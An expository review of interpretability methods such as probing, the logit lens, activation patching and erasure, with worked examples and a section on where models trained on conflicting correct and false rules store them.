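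The control task assumes that the activations contain no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because each label depends on the word, so an activation that identifies the word provides most of the information needed to predict the label. A good control therefore targets the specific shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patching in earlier states recovers it more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

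Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and count the bits she must send for Bob to recover them all. She sends the first block of t labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat:

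code length = t · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

For example, 100 yes-or-no labels can be encoded in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after 10 examples and 0.95 after 40, the total is 19 bits. If it gives only 0.6 after 10 examples but the same 0.95 after 40, the total is 37 bits. A shorter code means that the probe learned the labels from fewer examples.

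Code length ranked real and random labels correctly in a case where accuracy reversed them. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Code length also varied less across random seeds when Voita and Titov compared ELMo's two upper layers. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 to 97.31 percent) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 to 97.48), while the layers' code lengths stayed well separated.

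Even so, the answer to "which layer is better for parts of speech?" depends on the measure.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | Layer 1, slightly |
| Selectivity, same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Layer 2 |
| Code length, probe with two hidden layers (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | Layer 1 |

Selectivity can rise just because a layer retains less information about word identity, which makes the control task harder. Hewitt and Liang also point out that layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech. Code length doesn't rule this out, because a probe can also learn part of speech quickly from word identity.

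### When the label goes with something else

If a model applies the false rule mainly when *a* is large, a probe can predict which rule the model applies from the value of *a* alone. Splitting the prompts at random does not expose this, because the training and test sets contain the same pattern. The test prompts need to differ from the training prompts in whatever might reveal the label, such as the range of numbers, the wording of the template or the vocabulary.

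*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses different words in its probes' training and test sets. The rules are patterns of repetition such as ABBA, which might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in the training set and "oil pig pig oil" in the test set. Each prompt gives two full examples of one of six patterns, then the first three words of a third example. In Qwen3-8B-Base, probes identified the pattern most accurately in the middle layers, where a second probe was less accurate at identifying the last visible word. The three words narrow the six patterns to two, so a probe can score 50 percent from those words alone. Accuracy must exceed 50 percent to show that the state reflects the earlier examples.

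In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions was valid. Half were invalid, but the model answered yes every time. Linear probes on its activations scored 0.96, carried over to logical structures absent from their training data, and scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used exactly the same words as the valid one. Villuri et al. also warn that in studies where models write free answers, surface features of the answers and heuristic labels were enough to reproduce published probing results without access to activations.

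Probing a second model can show how much of a probe's score comes from the prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of up to 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which never produced the responses being predicted, because the prompts that derailed the larger model were more ambiguous. Only the remaining 14 points or so can reflect something specific to the larger model, and some of those may come from it representing the same prompt in more detail.

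### Which layer gets the credit

The highest accuracy on a probe curve is partly due to luck. Suppose probes on all 36 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each is tested on the same 200 prompts. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 86 percent on average. In practice, probes on different layers share most of their errors, so the effect is smaller but still present. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which applies probes to models of brain recordings, avoids the problem by choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data.

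That makes the score trustworthy, but the layer where it peaks can still be meaningless. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports, for each probe, the range of layers within one standard deviation of the peak. For one correctness probe on Qwen3-1.7B, that range covered nearly the whole network, so the paper draws no conclusion about depth from that peak.

Probes can also mislead because the residual stream is a running sum, so they can still find a number long after the layer that added it. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their probes on the change that each layer adds instead of the whole state. A probe on layer 20's change cannot succeed just because the number was already in the stream. It can still succeed if layer 20 copies or amplifies the number, so a good score shows that the layer writes the information, but an earlier layer may have computed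 it.

### Counting in Qwen3-8B

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) applied probes and the logit lens to the same states and got very different results. Each prompt was a passage that mentioned 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 cats among distractors such as dogs, followed by a question about how many cats there were. Garcia combined every count with the same passage lengths, spacings and numbers of distractors, so none of these predicted the count. Most of the results come from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and did badly on these prompts. In a version with counts from 1 to 9, the model's highest-ranked digit was right 13.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

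For the main comparison, Garcia averaged the residual-stream vectors at the positions where the passage mentions the animal. Linear probes predicted the count from these averaged vectors with an R² of 0.997 at the best layer and at least 0.977 at every layer reported. The logit lens, applied to the same vectors, did best at layer 21, where it ranked the right number above the other number tokens on 23.4 percent of prompts.

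The pooled state is an average that doesn't exist anywhere in the model, so a probe may recover information that the averaging created. For example, if the state at the first mention of a cat encodes the number 1, the second 2 and so on, the average over k mentions is (k + 1)/2. A linear probe can recover k from that average even if the total isn't available anywhere in the model.

This objection does not apply to the results at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts its answer from there. With counts from 1 to 9, a probe at layer 2 reached an R² of 0.993, and rounding its estimate gave the right count 96 percent of the time. In the main set of prompts, lens accuracy at the last token began to rise at layer 22, peaked at 41.6 percent at layer 26 and ended at 38.6 percent. Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to directions. One prompt in six has the answer 12, which Qwen3-8B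 writes as two tokens, and lens accuracy on those prompts never exceeded about 10 percent.

Garcia's explanation is geometric. A digit's logit depends on the dot product of the normalised state with that digit's row in the unembedding. If a higher count moves the state at right angles to all of these rows, the probe can detect the movement but the logits hardly change. The absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the number rows averaged 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means parallel, compared with 0.013 for random directions. A probe for the token that the model was about to predict had a cosine of 0.115, which shows that closer alignment is possible in a space this large.

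The paper concludes that the misalignment does not depend on the type of probe, but in the late layers regression gave a cosine of 0.011 and the difference of means gave 0.038, three times the random value. As the noise example showed, the difference of means better indicates how the state moves, so the count direction is probably nearly perpendicular to the digit rows, though less so than a random direction would be.

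A shuffled-label control makes it very unlikely that the probes just memorised their training data. Across 200 probes trained on shuffled counts, the average R² was −0.042 and the highest was 0.045, compared with 0.990 for the real counts.

Garcia tested the explanation further by fine-tuning only the unembedding's nine digit rows. Training them on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 hardly changed the cosine, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5 to 18.0 percent. Training the same rows on counting examples raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and counting accuracy to 51.5 percent. In the main comparison, this kind of training raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 percent when only digits were allowed as answers.

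The repaired model got every answer wrong when it could write any token, because it did not start with a digit. Garcia raised free-text accuracy from 7.2 to 83.1 percent with a different fix, using LoRA on the attention layers. LoRA trains small additions to existing weights. The count direction at layer 2 stayed at almost the same angle to the digit rows, but lens accuracy at the last layer rose from 9.3 to 71.8 percent. These results fit a model whose early layers already represented the count before LoRA, but whose later layers failed to turn it into a digit.

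However, the angle in an early layer cannot fully explain the failures. On more natural counting prompts in a chat format, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7 percent of the time, even though the probe's cosine was still only 0.015. Later layers can rotate a direction that the unembedding cannot read into one that it can, as in the two-token example in the previous section. In the failures, the later layers don't complete this rotation.

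### When probe and lens disagree

The logit lens is closely related to a probe. For two candidate answers, its margin is

margin = (u₁₅ − u₅) · norm(h)

where u₁₅ and u₅ are the unembedding rows for "15" and "5". For a fixed pair of answers, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the model. A trained probe can use any direction, while the lens can use only this one.

Agreement between the probe and the lens is stronger evidence than a good probe score alone. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, argues that a high lens score is more informative than a high probe score, because high-dimensional states make it easy for a probe to succeed. If both favour the correct answer on held-out prompts, the information is present in a form that the output can use. Testing whether the model does use it at that layer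 requires experiments that alter the state, for instance by removing the probe's direction.

In the counting study, probes can read the count at layers where the lens cannot. Before treating this as hidden knowledge, a researcher has to rule out the probe errors described above. If the result holds up, the lens's failure is not evidence that the model lacks the answer at that layer. Using the lens alone, a researcher would conclude that Qwen3-8B starts to represent the count about 20 layers later than it does. A tuned lens may not help either, since it is trained to predict the model's final output. Garcia fitted a map from each layer to the final layer's state, and reading digits from the result gave chance accuracy at every layer, while probes reached 100 percent.

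When two rules compete, if the lens shows the false answer leading but a well-controlled probe recovers the correct one, the false answer's lead may be an artefact of the lens. The probe result doesn't prove this, because a state can contain both answers.

The lens can also succeed where a probe fails. If every prompt has the same pair of answers, this should happen only when the probe has too little training data, because with enough data it could learn the lens's own weights. If the numbers change between prompts, the pair changes too, for example from 15 and 5 to 28 and 7. The lens uses the rows for each new pair, but a probe for "correct rule or false rule" has to find one direction that works for every pair, and there may not be one.

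If both fail, the information may be at another token position, or the layer may store it in a way that no linear method can read.

### Predicting the activations from the label

A probe score doesn't show how much of a state is about the label. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reversing the regression. Its encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of features, and 1 − R² gives the share of variance left unexplained. The researchers then leave out one feature and refit the probe. The increase in unexplained variance is that feature's contribution beyond all the others on the list. This also controls for confounds, provided they are on the list.

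The two kinds of probe can rank features differently. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, each at its best layer. But leaving out the speech sounds damaged the reconstruction of the activations more than leaving out the speaker did. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds in the top layers, although the sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there. In BERT, a text model, grammatical features improved the prediction of the activations even when word meanings were already included, so the grammar that ordinary probes find there is not just a by-product of word identity.

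For the bracket problem, the list could contain a, b, c, ac, the template and the rule the model goes on to follow. If leaving out the rule made no difference, a successful rule probe would probably be detecting one of the other features. The method favors features described by many numbers over those described by a single number, and its linear regression misses nonlinear relationships. A small share of the variance can also strongly affect the output, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

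## How do interventions test whether a located signal matters?

Lenses and probes read a state without changing it, so they can't show whether the model uses what they find. An intervention changes the state partway through a run, then runs the remaining layers on the changed state. The conclusions a researcher can draw from the result depend on what replaced the original state and how later layers respond.

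### Copying a state between matched prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts of equal length on which the model behaves differently. Suppose a model follows whichever rule the worked examples in its prompt use. The clean prompt shows two brackets expanded correctly, the corrupted prompt shows the same brackets expanded with the false rule, and both end with "3(x + 5) = 3x +". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

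1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved clean one.

recovery = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

If the margin of 15 over 5 is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.2 in the patched run, the recovery is (1.2 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 4.2/7 = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the margin, and 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. The same patch scores 0.77 if the researcher uses the probability of 15 (counting only the two candidates), because probabilities flatten out near 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin, partly because researchers who measure probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

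High recovery shows that the clean state is sufficient to restore the answer in that context. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher copies the corrupted state into the clean run and checks whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce 15 on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both, corrupting one breaks the answer, but restoring one isn't enough to recover it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) runs both tests on matched hazardous and benign questions and combines the results in a weighted sum. This is convenient for ranking layers, but the sum doesn't show whether a layer's state is sufficient or necessary.

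Patching traces only what differs between the prompts. In the example, the prompts differ in the rule, but a late state may contain the finished answer. Using different numbers in the source prompt helps to distinguish the rule from the answer. Suppose the clean prompt ends with "2(x + 7) = 2x +" and we patch its state into the corrupted prompt about 3(x + 5). If the output becomes 14, the state carried the answer or the numbers needed to compute it. If the output becomes 15, the state carried the rule, and the model applied it to the numbers in the corrupted prompt.

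Patching can also reveal more than the logit lens does. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 state at the word "Tower". Copying that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

The way researchers corrupt the prompt can change where a signal appears to be located. The original causal tracing experiments added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. When Zhang and Nanda repeated them on GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend swapping subjects instead.

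An effect at the chosen layers is also weak evidence of location if the other layers go untested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applied the same patch separately to four bands of a 12-layer model. The patch changed the logit difference by 0.447 in layers 0–2, 0.388 in layers 3–5, 0.443 in layers 6–8 and 0.133 in layers 9–11. The main experiment used layers 3–5, but the effect was slightly larger in both layers 0–2 and layers 6–8.

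### Moving a state into a neutral prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use patching to decode a state. They save a state from a source prompt and transform it if necessary. They then run the model on an unrelated target prompt, replace a placeholder token's state with the saved one at a chosen layer, and let the model continue. To read a single token, they can use a target prompt made of repetitions, such as "dog → dog; 41 → 41; ?", and insert the saved state at the question mark.

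On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, inserting a hidden state into a target prompt predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and a tuned lens from layer 10 onwards. A target prompt that asks for a description can also show how the model works out the meaning of a name across layers. States from successive layers at the last word of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

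A correct description shows that the later layers can get the information from the state without further help from the source prompt. The state may not have contained the finished answer, though. If it held only the numbers 3 and 5 and the correct rule, the remaining layers might do the multiplication and print 15. A correct description also doesn't show that the model uses the information in the original run. On two-step questions whose steps the model could answer separately, Ghandeharioun and colleagues raised accuracy from 20 to 50 percent by patching, so the ordinary run was not using information it had available.

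### Erasing what a probe finds

If a probe with weights w can read the rule from a state h, the most direct test is to remove that direction and see whether the output changes:

h′ = h − (w · h) w / |w|²

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeat this step, training a new probe each time, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They then compare the drop in the model's performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. A larger drop from erasing the information suggests that the model needs it, or something closely correlated with it.

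In BERT, probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94 percent. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent, while the random control lowered it to 90 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure.

Repeated erasure can remove much more than its target. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for detailed parts of speech, which took 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 15 percent, but it fell further, to 5 percent, in the random control. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average state and the average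 of the rest. Removing these 45 directions lowered accuracy to 65 percent, while random removal left it at 94 percent.

The more precise methods therefore support the claim that BERT uses this information, but some of the effects they measure are smaller. For grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues reported a loss of 87 points. The loss in the new study was 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property.

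When erasure has no effect, later layers may have rebuilt the information. Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time, and probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. They also found that, for masked words, erasure did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network.

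*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a newer study of how models compare numbers, finds a similar mismatch in reverse. It reports a clear geometric layout of number size in late layers, but moving states along it affected comparisons only when done in early layers. The late layers may still use number size in a form that one direction does not capture.

### Turning down or removing a layer

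Instead of targeting a particular signal, researchers can scale everything a layer adds:

h(l+1) = h(l) + α · change from layer l

With α = 1 the model runs normally, and with α = 0 the layer adds nothing. A change in the answer shows only that the output is sensitive to the layer. The layer might compute the rule, carry information about the numbers, or keep the state in the range that later layers normally receive. Removing a layer can even improve accuracy: when *TAPIOCA* (2026) scales down a layer selected by a pruning method, accuracy on a broad knowledge test rises almost steadily as α falls from 1 to 0. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) scales the last 15 percent of layers in the same way to test whether they correct earlier errors.

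A narrower version tests which later layers rely on an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recompute only that layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also intervenes on layers, and concludes that layers in the second half of a pretrained model do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. If that is true for the rule being studied, late layers are more likely to adjust an answer than to take part in a long calculation.

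### Why an important layer can look unimportant

Removing a layer that strongly supports an answer sometimes has little effect, because other layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the top token's logit. When they did this to layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would appear in this test to add only 0.6.

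Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 percent of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

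Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On their account, the components that seem to step in were already opposing the removed signal in the normal run, and removing the signal releases that opposition. They tested this on True/False judgements in four models by setting the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict to a series of intermediate values:

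contribution of a later component = baseline + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value and −1 when it has the value from the matching statement with the opposite truth value. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the original signal weakens. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values well.

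The scale also shows why setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Starting from the true statement, zero corresponds to λ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the verdict further towards False than setting it to the false statement's value of 2.

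Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Their data cover one task and one answer token, and they chose components whose weights favour words for truth or falsity. The results are good evidence for counterweights in True/False judgements, but they don't settle what causes self-repair on ordinary text.

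### States that the model never produces

Patching part of a state can create a combination that no prompt would produce, and the model may respond in a way it normally never does. Suppose the state is (1, 0) under the correct rule and (−1, 0) under the false rule, and later layers use only the second entry. Copying the whole correct-rule state into the false-rule run has no effect on the output. But copying only its component along the direction (1, 1) produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry is now 1, although it is 0 in both natural states. A researcher could mistakenly conclude that the direction (1, 1) carries the rule. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this kind of result an interpretability illusion.

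Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods shift a model's internal states away from their natural distribution: adding average differences, rebuilding states with sparse autoencoders, and patching learned subspaces. This shift is harmless to a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on later layers, but it undermines the claim if it activates a normally dormant pathway, even when the output matches the researcher's prediction. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift with a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, which they present as an initial solution.

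The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched states that are far from clean ones, measuring distance relative to how much the clean states vary. Its default threshold is 2, but that needs adjusting for large vectors. If clean states follow a Gaussian distribution in 2,560 dimensions, a typical clean state is already about 50 from the mean by this measure.

### Does the location show where to edit?

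*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether changing a layer's weights edits a fact more successfully when causal tracing locates the fact in that layer. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. The main editing method scored above 96 percent on average in every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, but it also makes a successful edit very weak evidence of where a fact was stored.

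Research suggests that the mismatch depends on the model and the kind of change. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) adds vectors to a model's state to make it perform tasks such as forming plurals, and finds that the layers where this works best overlap substantially with those where patching recovers the task. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that tracing peaked in early layers of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, but editing those layers damaged general abilities, so it edits middle layers instead.

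The rest of the network can also block the effect of an edit made at the right location. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) identifies layers that write wrong minus signs in mathematical answers. Subtracting the relevant direction worked only partly in Qwen, where other layers counteract the minus sign, and hardly at all in Phi. So a failed edit doesn't prove that the location was wrong. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) finds that a model's response to a weak intervention predicts its response to a strong one much better than localisation alone does.

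### The minimum evidence for a location

To say that the false rule is located in layer 12, a study needs at least these results:

1. **The state carries a rule.** On new prompts where the two rules disagree, copying the state from a prompt with different numbers produces the answer that the false rule gives for the target prompt's numbers.
2. **The layer itself contributes.** Patching only what layer 12 adds, instead of the whole residual stream, still moves the answer towards the false rule.
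3. **The model relies on that contribution.** Replacing it in a run that follows the false rule weakens the false answer. If the effect is small, the study also measures whether later layers compensate.
4. **The effect is specific.** The same patch does much less in other layers, and neither a random vector of the same size nor a state from a prompt that follows the same rule has a similar effect. The patched states also stay within the range of natural ones.

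The first result alone supports the conclusion that the rule is available by layer 12, but an earlier layer may have put it there. If several neighbouring layers pass the other tests about equally well, the location is that band of layers.

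## Where does a model trained on both a correct and a false rule keep them?

Nobody appears to have directly measured where a model trained on both a correct and a false rule keeps them. Krestnikov trained models on matching correct and false solutions, but studied only their outputs. The studies that look inside models use random errors, false facts or pairs of correct rules instead of one consistent false rule. In two of them, the wrong answer overtakes the right one in the last layers, but only one of these results is convincing.

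### How strongly such models prefer the correct rule

Krestnikov trained transformers of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions. In the main experiments, which used models of up to 86 million parameters, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. In the random condition, the error comes from a finite set of plausible mistakes, averaging 12 per problem. In the coherent condition, the same false rule, such as a(b+c) = ab + c, applies to every problem of a given type.

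Studies of contradictory data usually report pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This measure favours the correct side whenever the errors vary. Suppose an error can take ten equally common forms. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. It wins every comparison, although half of its probability goes to wrong solutions. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator can produce:

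share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution i))

A model that reproduces training frequencies has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many forms the error takes.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
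| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model had a modest preference for the correct solution, which pair accuracy greatly exaggerates. The low shares in smaller models aren't evidence of a preference for errors, because even after training on similar problems without errors, the smallest model gave 36 percent of the probability to wrong solutions it had never seen, compared with 0.3 percent for the largest.

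With one coherent false rule, the models split the probability about evenly between the correct and false solutions at every size. The correct solution's share was slightly below 50 percent, partly because the false solutions are shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. On pairs of equal length, its share was 46.7 to 49.3 percent. A small difference in frequency could shift this split. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because the rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. Some consistent errors compete less well with the correct rule. When a different false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters.

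The correct solution's share also falls when the model can predict the error from the problem. In one experiment, the false solution adds an offset to a product, and the last digit of one number in the problem selects the offset from a fixed table of ten. In models of 418 million parameters or more, the correct solution's share was 43 to 45 percent with this predictable error and 54 to 57 percent with a random one. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1 percent of the probability when compared with only the one error that the table selects, so the lower overall share doesn't establish that the models preferred the false rule. Lower confidence in the correct answer could also explain it.

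The latest version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first version: that models reject a false system more strongly as its description gets longer, that they give coherent errors an advantage over the truth, and that they prefer the correct answer at every size. The evidence for the first claim came largely from pair accuracy. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to two, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct share stayed almost the same, at 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two.

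These results are all behavioural, so they don't show where the model keeps either rule. If a model splits evenly between two answers, a single layer could produce both, or a separate layer could produce each.

### Random errors on top of the right sum

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had a random wrong sum. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the corresponding digit of the right sum, so the model had to memorise the wrong sums. Early in training, the model gave the right sums for these problems too, although it had only been shown the wrong ones. It began to memorise the wrong sums only after about 5,000 steps.

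The finished model still computed the right answer before it gave the memorised one. On the problems with wrong labels, the logit lens's top choice for the first digit one layer before the end matched the right sum about 50 percent of the time and the memorised sum about 10 percent. After the last layer, these figures were about 0 and 100 percent. A constant lens bias towards certain digits can't explain the 50 percent, because always guessing the most common first digit would be right only about 22 percent of the time.

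The memorised answers also seem to depend on the normal calculation. Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. A model has to identify Adam's mentor to work out the answer, but not to recall a memorised one. Removing the linear information about the mentor from the model's state lowered the probability of memorised wrong answers, especially at layer 2, though it harmed correct answers to new questions more. Some of the damage may be unrelated to the mentor, because the procedure removed many directions and the random control removed only one.

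Du and colleagues provide good evidence that a small model can compute a correct answer and then override it near the output. But the errors they used were random, so the model couldn't calculate them from a rule. If the false answers followed a rule, the model could calculate them as early as the correct ones and wouldn't have to override anything in the last layer.

### False facts and the late reversal

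In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of facts the models already knew, for instance that the fastest animal is the cheetah (true) or the tiger (false). The models gave the false answer 27 to 33 percent of the time when half of the versions were false, and more than 55 percent of the time when at least 90 percent were false.

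The researchers used the logit lens to follow the margin between the correct and the false answer in the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers. In the models that had seen mostly false versions, the margin, averaged over 52 questions, was close to zero in the middle layers and fell sharply from about layer 25.

| False versions in the training text | Average margin near the output |
|---|---|
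| 10% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | −1.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 |
| 100% | −7.3 |

Churina and colleagues conclude that the false training mainly disrupts the late layers, while earlier layers continue to process the correct facts. The lens readings are weak evidence for this. On the cheetah question, the lens scored "cheetah" about 18 logits above "tiger" at layer 0, before any layer had run. The state at the last position was still just the embedding of the prompt's last token, which contains no information about the question, so the difference must come from the lens.

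A margin near zero in the middle layers doesn't show that the correct fact survives there, because a state with neither answer would produce the same margin. When only 10 percent of the versions were false, the correct answer also had a strong lead in the late layers, so these may just be the layers where the lens can read an answer, whether correct or false.

Patching has a similar problem. Copying the clean model's state at the last prompt position into the retrained model restored up to 56.8 percent of the flipped answers, and worked best in layers 29 to 36. But a state so close to the output already contains most of the clean model's answer, so late patches would work well no matter where the false fact was stored.

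Other tests gave more mixed results. Zeroing single attention heads had the largest effects in late layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, but some of the influential heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model were in layer 1. The clean and retrained models' activations were least similar in the earliest and last layers, so the false training also changed the early layers.

Even if the late reversal is real, it may depend on the order of training. Qwen2.5 had learned the true facts long before it was trained on the false ones. A model that learns both from the start might not store the false ones in later layers.

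### Can a probe tell which rule applies?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on number sequences that follow one of two rules:

rule A: next = last + second-last

rule B: next = 2 · last + 3 · second-last

Both rules keep only the remainder after division by 127. Starting from 1 and 2, rule A continues with 3, 5, 8 and rule B with 7, 20, 61. The input never includes the rule's name, so the model has to infer the rule from the numbers.

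Linear probes on the first layer did not distinguish the rules in any model, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.49. In the second layer of the two-layer models, probes on the MLP's hidden units scored 0.996 to 0.999. Scores for probes on the second layer's attention outputs varied much more, from 0.502 in one model to 0.991 in another. These probes used activations from components inside a layer, not the residual stream.

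A transformer with only one layer can apply both rules, so distinguishing them does not require a second layer. Chen and colleagues gave a one-layer model six random numbers followed by two that continued the sequence under one of the rules. It predicted the next number correctly 99.5 percent of the time for rule A and 100 percent for rule B, yet probes on that model scored only 0.49. A network can evidently produce the right number without a linear signal for the rule at the sites these probes read. The probes may have missed a weak signal, though, since they were trained on only 2,000 sequences with up to 4,096 features.

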